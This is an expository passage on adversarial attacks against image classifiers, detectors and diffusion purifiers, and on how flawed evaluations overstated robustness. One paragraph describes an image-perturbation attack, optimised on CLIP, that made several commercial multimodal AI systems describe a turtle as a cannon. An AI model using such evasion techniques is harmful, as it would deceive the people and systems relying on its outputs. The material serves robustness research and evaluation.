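The detector rejects a picture when the sum of s₁ and s₂ is too large. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, so s₂ is abnormally large, as with the second picture in the table. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, so s₂ is small, but noise easily changes the label back, which makes s₁ large. Roth and colleagues averaged PGD over noise, which lowers s₁ but leaves the classifier too confident, so their detector could still recognise the resulting pictures.

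The new attack aimed for ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean picture x_t from another class and used PGD to find a changed picture x′ within the budget that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

Here z is the whole list of scores, so the attacked cat image should get the same scores as a real dog image. They then applied EOT to this objective so that the scores also matched under noise.

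| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Attacked pictures detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.1% |
| PGD averaged over noise, by Roth and colleagues | 71.4% |
| Matching a clean picture's scores, detector with one kind of noise | 17% |
| Matching a clean picture's scores, detector with ten kinds of noise | 10% |
| Matching scores under noise as well | 0% |

The score-matching attack fooled the classifier every time. Using ten kinds of noise made the detector slightly worse, because each test had to be more lenient to keep the total false-alarm rate the same.

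Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found much the same attack. They calculated the average scores of clean pictures in each class, with and without noise, and made attacked pictures imitate both averages. When set to flag 5 percent of clean pictures, the detector flagged at most 2.2 percent of these attacked ones. It caught between 49 and 88 percent of pictures attacked using PGD averaged over noise, depending on the strength of the noise.

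Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector by training a small network to recognise the imitations. It caught 62.7 percent of them, but the rate fell to 1.7 percent when the attacker targeted this network too. Repeatedly retraining the detector against new attacks raised the rate only to 2.9 percent. They argue that stable scores under noise are a side effect that a network does not need to classify well, so an attacker can imitate them while still getting the wrong label.

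Noise that averages zero does not change a linear classifier's average scores, so any drift under such noise comes only from how a classifier's scores curve around a picture. An attacker can search for a misclassified picture around which the scores curve as little as they do around a natural photograph. This may be harder on an adversarially trained network, where it is difficult to match the scores of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work there.

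### Two demands meant to conflict

An attacker can make an image resist noise by moving it farther past the boundary, so that small random changes will not bring it back. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) designed a detector to catch this. Small changes can make a classifier mislabel natural images, so an image that lacks such nearby errors would be suspicious.

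The detector makes two demands.

1. The picture must tolerate noise. The detector adds Gaussian noise and adds up the changes in all the class probabilities. It rejects the picture if the total is too large.
2. The picture must lie near a boundary. The detector attacks the picture itself and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label. It rejects the picture if the count is too high. One version aims for a randomly chosen class and another for any different class.

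Yu and colleagues support the second demand with theorems about high-dimensional spaces, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues that proved uninformative for realistic photographs. But they also measured it and found that natural ImageNet pictures needed very few steps to reach a randomly chosen class. Roth and colleagues had found a small difference in the same direction on CIFAR-10, where the average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for natural pictures and 0.37 for attacked ones.

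On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.03, the detector caught at least 97.6 percent of attacks by someone unaware of it, with 5 percent false alarms. For an informed attacker, Yu and colleagues wrote an objective with four terms:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

L₁ rewards the wrong label, and L₂ rewards stability under noise. L₃ rewards images that one gradient step can push into another chosen class, and L₄ rewards images that one step can push out of the wrong class. L₃ and L₄ make the image behave as if it were close to a decision boundary. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is often visible.

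Against this attack, the worst detection rate was 49 percent with 20 percent false alarms, or 26.4 percent with 10 percent false alarms. An older detector caught almost nothing. As intended, evading one test seemed to make the attack easier to catch with the other. When the attack used PGD with small steps, the noise test caught 58.5 percent of the attacked pictures and the test against a chosen class caught 20.5 percent. With larger steps, the noise test caught 6.6 percent and the test against a chosen class caught 72.4 percent.

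In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 37.4 percent of attacks, with a 20 percent false alarm rate. Yu and colleagues advised against using it on such data because their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network. They also acknowledged that the method was slow, taking about five seconds per clean image, and did not claim that it would stop every informed attacker.

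Their results show that this four-term attack failed to meet both demands, but another search could still find pictures that do. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could balance four terms with only one adjustable weight, so they optimised just one. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make a confidently misclassified picture x′, without considering the detector. Then they searched along the line between it and the original x,

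x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x,

for a point that passed both tests.

Suppose the label changes from "cat" to "dog" at α = 0.40. The picture is robust enough to noise when α is above 0.55, and close enough to the boundary when α is below 0.65. The search first tries 0.50, where noise still changes the prediction too much. It then moves halfway towards x′, to 0.75, where the picture is too far from the boundary. Next it tries 0.625, where the picture is wrongly labelled and passes both tests. If a picture fails both tests, the attacker makes a new x′ and starts again.

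Using the budgets that Yu and colleagues chose, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet with this attack, and the detector caught none of the pictures. The two demands conflicted somewhat, since moving away from the boundary helped with one and hurt with the other, but a range of distances usually satisfied both.

The code by Yu and colleagues also left out the sign function from PGD, so the length of each step depended on the gradient's size, which can be near 1 when the classifier is undecided and below 0.00001 when it is confident. This weakened the attack they used to test their defence and made the detector's step count a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, so their result does not show how well a corrected version would do.

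### What went wrong in the designers' own tests

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, including these two detectors. Almost no designers had done adaptive testing in 2017, and about a third had in 2018. Nearly all of those in the new study had tried it, although three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, because the designers had made their mistakes in applying existing ones.

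The table shows six of the other defences, all on CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the rest.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Only ten steps, with steps that were too small |
| Ensemble using error-correcting codes | 57% | Below 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients |
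| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients were valid only over tiny distances |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net, which drops and reconstructs pixels, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Did not average over random choices at each step |
| Detectors trained on attacks, used as a classifier | 55% | 37% | The objective could improve without bringing the attack closer to success |

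Some of the original results were warning signs. The ensemble with error-correcting codes was still nearly 40 percent accurate at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture plain grey. Its designers took the overall decline in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. For one version of Mixup inference, the supposedly adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence, even though knowing about the defence should have helped a lot.

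Tramèr and colleagues also found that designers often tested a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. The attacks that worked varied between defences. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, so its output jumps constantly. Tramèr's team beat it by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the picture. For the diverse ensemble, they used more and larger steps, then an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and follows the boundary back towards the original. They beat another detector by matching the internal features of a clean picture. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that the team broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

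They state the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A defence that withstands an old attack, even an adaptive one written for another defence, has therefore passed only a first check.

Some robustness remained. Mixup inference fell to roughly the level of the adversarially trained network it was built on. ME-Net without adversarial training kept about 15 percent accuracy. Its underlying network was somewhat robust even without the reconstruction step, which suggests that training on incomplete images had made its features somewhat more robust. But ME-Net combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which reached over 40 percent accuracy on the same type of network.

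### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an attack is closely connected to finding the right label, even though detection seems easier. A detector is robust at distance ε for a picture if it labels the clean picture correctly and, for every changed version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

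1. Give the possibly attacked picture to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of that picture.

Suppose ε = 8 and pictures are points on a line, with the clean picture at 0. An attacker who may move it by 4 places it at 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8. It will find an accepted picture, because the clean one at 0 is in that range. If it finds another accepted picture first, that picture is at most 8 from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code can repair half as many errors as it can detect.

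The proof shows that the classifier would need no more training data than the detector. But for a neural network, the search in the second step is far too slow to be practical, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier or rule out a good detector.

Tramèr's sceptical conclusion also depends on the assumption that unlimited computing time when labelling a picture would not make robust classification much easier. He supports this with evidence that training data is the main limit. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the training pictures but does much worse on new ones. If extra computing time helped a lot, a strong detector would be less surprising.

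The result allows a detector to handle about twice the budget of a comparable classifier. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this ratio. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent at a budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37 percent at 8/255.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30 percent. Most designers had tested only static attacks.

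*The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed this check. Its results implied at least 66 percent accuracy at 4/255, which is below the best classifier's 79 percent. But attackers had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The check can expose implausible claims, but it doesn't catch every false one.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The evidence for several recent detectors still comes from their designers' own attacks, so it cannot show that they would withstand an outsider's. These tests do account for the earlier failures. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistent changes between a network's layers. Its adaptive attack uses BPDA where the detector would block gradients, and combines a term for causing an error with one for avoiding detection. The designers tried different weights for the two terms, which addresses one problem with the four-term attack on the earlier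 detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, also includes attacks on the classifier and detector together.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) compares its detector with others under adaptive attacks, each written against the score of the detector being tested. Its detector did best on all three datasets. However, a version without the "signature" that guides its training separated clean from attacked pictures better under these attacks, so the signature does not explain the detector's resistance to them.

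Another approach is to monitor the sequence of images a user submits, because an attacker who sees only the model's outputs may have to send many similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an adaptive attack on such systems, still succeeded against its detector, but only by adding a large amount of noise. The detector's designers argue that this much noise defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. This kind of detector has much less evidence to use in a transfer attack, where the attacker may submit only one image.

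Independent tests can show how much a detector's results depend on the settings its designers chose. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined AmI, an older detector. AmI missed three attacked images at its default setting but caught them after the researchers changed one parameter. They concluded that AmI's excellent published detection rate came from tuning that parameter.

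## Restoring images with a diffusion model

JPEG compression and blurring are based on only a rough idea of what photographs look like. Diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, learn a far more detailed one from large collections of pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) presented DiffPure, a defence that uses such a model to restore every picture before classifying it.

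### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a clean picture x and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The time t sets the amount of noise, with α_t falling from 1 at t = 0, where the picture is clean, to almost 0 at t = 1, where only noise is left. The network takes x_t and t as input and predicts ε, and training minimises the average squared error of this prediction.

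Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so a good prediction depends on which pictures are common. The network therefore learns about natural images by learning to remove noise. If y is a picture with noise of strength σ, the best estimate of the clean picture is

y + σ²∇log p(y),

where p is the probability density of noisy pictures. In other words, the correction points towards more probable pictures. An image generator starts from pure noise and applies many small corrections, usually adding a little fresh noise after each one.

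DiffPure starts from the picture it has to classify instead.

1. Add noise to the picture, up to a chosen time t*.
2. Remove the noise in small steps, back to t = 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes, so that a good model of natural images can then turn the noisy picture back into a natural one. There must be enough noise to hide the attack but not so much that it destroys the object. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

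Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures become more alike as noise increases. But so do the distributions of cat and dog pictures, so the theorem does not guarantee that a restored picture keeps its correct class. Nie and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the restored picture and the clean one. The bound equals the length of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*, so it never guarantees that restoration brings the picture closer to the original.

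The case for DiffPure therefore depended on its test results. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, averaged its gradients over 20 random purifications (EOT), and attacked 512 images from each dataset.

| Pictures and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% |
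| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 73.63% | 43.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 65 percent. DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks that nobody had prepared it for. Against an attack that slightly bends the picture, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 55.0 percent accuracy, compared with 4.8 percent for a network trained on L-infinity attacks.

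### Gradients through a long chain

At t* = 0.1, the purifier typically runs its network 100 times in a row. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work back through all these steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode along the chain, and the purifier's randomness.

Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the chain. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated the gradient directly through a shorter chain that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They used the short chain only to prepare the attack, then tested the attack on the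 full purifier.

They also compared AutoAttack with PGD averaged over random purifications. The table combines their results with the original one for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Shorter chain | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Both changes mattered, since PGD was less effective than AutoAttack with the poor gradients but much more effective with the good ones. BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged, had been the usual test for such defences, but accuracy under it was still 81.45 percent.

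On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 38.71 percent accuracy, close to the original claim. Lee and Kim then designed a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, using less noise in the early rounds, and averages ten such runs. It reached 55.82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 42.15 percent on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks in their comparison did slightly worse on ImageNet, where the best reached 39.11 percent, but better on CIFAR-10, where they reached about 66 percent.

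Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy, in one case from 69.03 percent to 58.24 percent. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but they had used the weaker test.

Other researchers got similar figures with different methods. *ADBM* (2024) calculated the full gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest, and found 45.83 percent for DiffPure.

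### How to score a defence that makes random choices

All these tests purified the finished attack picture once and checked the resulting label. But DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same picture may be labeled correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

Suppose pictures have a single pixel. Natural cat pictures have the value 0.30 and natural dog pictures 0.70. The purifier adds noise with σ = 0.10 and moves the result to the nearer natural value, which the classifier then labels perfectly. The table shows how often a cat picture is labeled "dog".

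| Cat picture | Wrong on a single run | Wrong at least once in ten runs | Wrong at least six times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0.30 | 2.3% | 21% | Below 0.001% |
| Brightened to 0.35 | 6.7% | 50% | About 0.001% |
| Brightened to 0.55 | 69% | Above 99.9% | 83% |

With the small change, the defence looks strong on a single run, useless if the attacker has ten tries, and almost perfect if the defender takes a majority vote.

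Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a picture should count as safe only if all ten runs label it correctly. This standard suits systems such as face login, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Under ordinary PGD, DiffPure with the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier had an average accuracy of 52.73 percent on CIFAR-10, but only 31.05 percent when all ten runs had to be correct.

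This standard is severe even without an attacker. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 90.98 percent, but the classifier got only 76.56 percent of them right in all ten runs, so some of its apparent weakness under attack is ordinary unreliability.

Wang and colleagues also criticised how EOT averages gradients. If brightening a pixel causes errors in half the purifications and darkening it causes errors in the other half, the average gradient may be close to zero, stalling the attack. An attacker who ignored one half could succeed half the time. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It cut average accuracy to 42.54 percent and accuracy over all ten runs to 22.66 percent.

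### Steering the purifier

The one-pixel example also shows how an attacker can use the purifier. Brightening the cat picture from 0.30 to 0.35 nearly triples the chance that the purifier turns it into a dog. The classifier then correctly labels the restored picture a dog. A purifier can therefore return a natural image of the wrong class.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attacker does not have to find a change that survives cleaning, because the purifier can create the damage itself. The purifier's corrections come from a neural network that makes errors, and they depend on the picture the attacker supplies. By calculating gradients through the purifier and classifier together, the attacker can work out how to change that picture so that the purifier produces outputs the classifier gets wrong.

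They state this as a theorem about the adaptive attack. The theorem holds if the system is smooth and the attacker averages over enough random purifications. It identifies what the attack optimises, but not how far an attacker can steer the purifier within a given budget. That has to be measured by testing, and Kassis and colleagues found that faulty gradients had weakened many earlier tests.

Because of rounding, programs that recompute the chain to save memory could use slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. At DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. The published code for DiffHammer had another fault. It combined gradients for large denoising steps with images from a chain of small steps. Correcting the gradients lowered accuracy over all ten runs under the same attack from 22.66 to 10.16 percent.

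Faulty gradients exaggerated robustness even more for purifiers that use guidance, which compares the picture with the original during denoising to keep it from drifting too far. With guidance, the original affects the result at every step, and earlier programs did not account for this influence. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the original only for guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67 percent. Kassis and colleagues found that only 2.73 percent of pictures got the right label on all 128 runs, and that a majority vote was right for only 25.78 percent.

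Correct gradients made little difference to Lee and Kim's result for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps and measured 48.05 percent accuracy when they scored a single purification. The shorter chain was already a good approximation, and most of the later drop in the headline figures came from stricter scoring.

### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues consider it unsound to purify a picture only once, because an attacker can often resubmit it. They recommend purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. The next table shows how the estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 changed. The first two rows are for WideResNet-28-10 and the others for WideResNet-70-16, on which Lee and Kim found 51.13 percent.

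| Test | What counts as a correct result | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | One run | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | All ten runs | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, standard attack | All ten runs | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected DiffHammer | All ten runs | 10.16% |
| Kassis and colleagues, standard attack | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |

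Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap between 17.19 and 10.16 percent to chance and argue that special attacks such as DiffHammer offer no advantage once the gradients are computed correctly. The gap is 18 of their 256 test pictures, more than chance would usually produce. Under majority voting, though, the two attacks differed by only three pictures, and against a guided purifier DiffHammer did clearly worse.

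Voting protects a picture if most purifications give it the right label, but makes an error nearly certain if most give it the wrong one. This explains why Lee and Kim found that combining many runs improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure classified 12.11 percent of pictures correctly on all eight runs and 29.69 percent by majority vote. An adversarially trained network of the same design had reached 39.25 percent in the comparison by Nie and colleagues.

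Some robustness remains under voting, since an undefended network would score about zero, but the source of that robustness is less clear. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knew the purifier's random choices, and concluded that the protection comes mainly from randomness rather than from removing the attack. An early result by Nie and colleagues also suggests this. When they removed the random noise from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.64 to 39.86 percent. The 2024 paper proposes training the diffusion model on attacked pictures so that it learns to remove attacks as well as noise.

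### An attack made of smooth changes

Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and the purifier's noise easily hides such fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues therefore developed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, more like a change in shading. It learns a separate blurring filter for each pixel together with direct changes to the picture.

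This attack can change any pixel by any amount, but it must keep the picture within a set distance of the original on LPIPS, a measure that compares how a trained network responds to two pictures. Under majority voting, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13 percent on CIFAR-10, even with 128 purifications per picture, and to zero on all three ImageNet classifiers.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for a budget of 8/255, because the attacker is allowed to make different changes. The claim that people would not notice the changes also depends on the LPIPS threshold, which Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work. But the result seriously weakens one of the main arguments for DiffPure, its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar attacks. An adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did no better, with 0.78 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

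### Costs, and newer purifiers

Attacking a purifier takes far more computation than attacking an ordinary classifier. An attack with 100 steps, ten purifications per step, and 100 denoising steps per purification runs the diffusion network 100,000 times for one picture, not counting the gradient calculations. DiffHammer reduces this by calculating the full gradient for only one representative purification, and it usually needs only 10 to 30 attack steps.

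Defending also takes a lot of computation. One purification takes about 100 runs of the diffusion network, so voting over ten purifications takes about 1,000 runs for every picture, including the harmless ones. Nie and colleagues considered even a single purification too slow for real-time use.

The computation required also limits how precisely researchers can measure robustness. With 256 pictures, a result near 39 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

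*TARO*, a purifier from 2026, repeatedly adjusts the picture using the diffusion model's estimates at both high and low noise levels, rather than adding noise and removing it once. The high-noise estimates are smooth and contain less of the attack, while the low-noise estimates restore detail. One version also includes a separate model of what attacks look like, trained on attacked pictures.

Its designers tested that version with the smooth attack by Kassis and colleagues. It kept 90.10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a purifier of the DiffPure type fell to zero. AAOpt, an earlier method by the same researchers, kept 85.41 percent. The tests used only 64 pictures, in three trials, because the attack required so much computation.

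The results for ordinary pixel budgets depend more on how the attacker computes the gradients. Without the model of attacks, *TARO* kept about 88 percent accuracy under PGD, but that test used a one-step approximation of the gradient. AutoAttack, run through the full purification process on 128 pictures, reduced that version's accuracy to 71.09 percent. The version with the model of attacks kept 87.50 percent, 3.5 points below its clean accuracy.

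If these figures hold, they are well above any that have held up for DiffPure. But they come from the designers' own attacks, including AutoAttack, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points compared with PGD in Lee and Kim's experiments. A harder test would use PGD with full gradients on more pictures and report separate scores for single runs and repeated tries.

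## An ensemble modelled on human vision, and a disputed attack on it

People recognise a cat from many angles and distances, and the small changes that fool a classifier rarely fool them. Some researchers have therefore tried to copy the eye instead of cleaning the picture. The eye sees sharply only at the centre of its field of view. *Foveation* (2026), a review of vision models that copy this arrangement, notes that many earlier works proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples. In experiments by Harrington and Deza, people made the same kinds of mistakes with pictures that imitate peripheral vision as with pictures generated from adversarially trained networks.

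*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds a defence on a different feature of human sight. The eye and the object both move, so the brain gets a stream of slightly different views, while an ordinary classifier gets one sharp picture.

### One picture at four resolutions

The eye constantly makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades. Even the smallest of these moves the image on the retina by about two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree), which is more than the finest detail the eye can resolve, or at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that these movements refresh the light-sensitive cells and stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust. Larger eye movements bring an object onto parts of the retina with different sharpness and colour sensitivity.

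Their classifier imitates this in three steps.

1. Shrink a 32-pixel picture to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and keep the original as a fourth copy.
2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Enlarge the copies to the same size and stack them, so that the network receives twelve values at each position instead of three.

The network classifies the whole stack at once. The smallest copy contains only 48 values, compared with 3,072 in the original. If each value is the average of a block of 64 pixels, a fine pattern that brightens half of them and darkens the rest equally leaves that value unchanged. To change it, an attacker has to brighten or darken the block overall. This restricts which patterns the attacker can use, but the usual budget still allows each coarse value to move by the full eight steps, since brightening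 all 64 pixels by eight also raises their average by eight.

### A vote among the layers

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet152. When they attacked the network's final output so that it would label an image of a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly fooled classifiers in the same part of the network.

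They therefore combined the layers' predictions by vote, but their tests show only that an attack on one layer usually doesn't fool the others. The attacks did not target many layers at once, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that an attacker could fool a classifier and a separate detector with the same change.

An ordinary ensemble averages its members' scores, so one very confident member can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their alternative, CrossMax, on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across layers. Finally, it takes an intermediate score for each class, such as the median or the third highest, and chooses the class where that score is highest.

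In this invented example, an attacker has fooled one layer out of three.

| Layer | Cat and dog scores | After both subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 and 2 | 0 and −3 |
| Second | 4 and 2 | 0 and −2 |
| Third, attacked | 1 and 12 | −11 and 0 |
| Average | 3.3 and 5.3 | −3.7 and −1.7 |
| Median | 4 and 2 | 0 and −2 |

The average gives "dog" and the median gives "cat", with or without the subtractions. But in tests on ten ResNet18 networks with a budget of 4/255, the median alone kept only 4 percent accuracy. Adding both subtractions raised this to 22 percent, and reversing their order lowered it to zero.

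The layer that supplies the middling value can change as the attacker changes the picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this because it gives the attacker a moving target. But it also makes the gradient less informative, because the gradient mostly reflects the few layers that currently determine the result, and after a step that fools them, other layers may determine it instead. This hinders PGD even if some change within the budget would fool most of the layers.

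### The claimed accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with a version of AutoAttack designed for classifiers that make random choices, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also tried adding a little adversarial training with the one-step fast gradient sign method. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training added | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adversarial training added |
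|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions | 41.44% | 46.88% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
| With a vote among layers | 53.12% | 67.94% | 46.29% | 47.85% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.88% | 78.13% | 48.16% | 51.28% |

The best earlier networks all relied on adversarial training and had reached 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10 and 42.67 percent on CIFAR-100. If the new figures were right, a few rounds of ordinary training could match or beat the results of years of work on adversarial training.

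The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 pictures, so their margin of error is seven or eight points and the lead there could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the results also include a lower figure of 37.32 percent after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks. The headline figure of 48.16 percent probably comes from showing the finished attack pictures to the network again, when new random noise may restore some of the correct labels.

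Combining three versions of the four-resolution network, saved near the end of the same training run, increased its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.44 to 67.97 percent. This gain should also have raised suspicion, because such similar versions should share most of their weaknesses, so a change that fools one should often fool all three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found the gain somewhat surprising, but gradient masking would easily explain it.

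They checked for masking by replacing the middling value with a plain average. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy from 57.81 to 39.06 percent, and they argued that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the averaged version still had the random noise, the shifts and both subtractions, any of which could have misled the attack.

They also cited the appearance of the attacks as evidence of robustness. Attacks on an ordinary network look like static, but attacks on theirs split a pear into two apples and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They hypothesised that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people. These examples allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit. A network can respond sensibly to changes this large and still misclassify images close to the original.

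The same idea also worked for attacking other systems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built image changes as sums of patterns at many resolutions and optimised the changes on public versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. At a budget of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus, all commercial systems of 2024, described a picture of a sea turtle as a cannon. Google's Gemini Advanced still described only a turtle at 40/255, but at 70/255 it described a turtle firing a cannon. Preparing the attack took about a minute on one graphics processor.

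### Fort's comparison with alignment

Fort set out a wider purpose for this work in the essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024). It calls the problem a "baby version" of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. People teach a network to recognise a tortoise through labelled examples because they cannot write down how they recognise one themselves. They also cannot write down all their values, so they have to convey them to AI systems in similarly indirect ways.

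Fort argues that in both cases a system can agree with people on nearly every ordinary test and still disagree badly in rare situations that only a deliberate search will find. Fort also compares adversarial training, which corrects errors one by one, with the safety training of chatbots, which users routinely get around. Vision is the easier problem and has established benchmarks, so Fort thinks researchers should solve it first.

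The comparison is most convincing as an argument about testing, and less convincing as a reason to expect that a solution for vision would carry over. A researcher who attacks a classifier knows the right label and can measure how far the picture has changed, but people often disagree about what an AI system should do. Fort has continued to make the comparison, and Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment".

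### The attack and its error

Three months after the essay, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), which describes an adaptive attack on the defence. They concluded that the defence's random choices and method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Their attack used standard techniques for such defences and ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each refining the last result. It reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero.

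But their code let the attack exceed its own limit, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. PGD should keep every pixel within eight brightness steps of its original value. The program did this within each round, but at the start of the next round it treated the already altered picture as the original and allowed another eight steps.

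A correct attack may move a pixel with an original value of 60 anywhere between 52 and 68. With the error, the pixel could reach 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 in the twentieth, a change of 160 steps. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8 steps after two rounds and 30.5 after four. One of the resulting pictures had changes of 83 steps, which anyone could see.

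Fort had tried to reproduce the attack with a program that tracked the size of the changes, got different results, and then found the fault in the attackers' code. Zhang confirmed the fault by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* acknowledges the error, thanks Fort and gives new figures.

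| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| First version of the attack, over the limit | Near zero | Near zero |
| Corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
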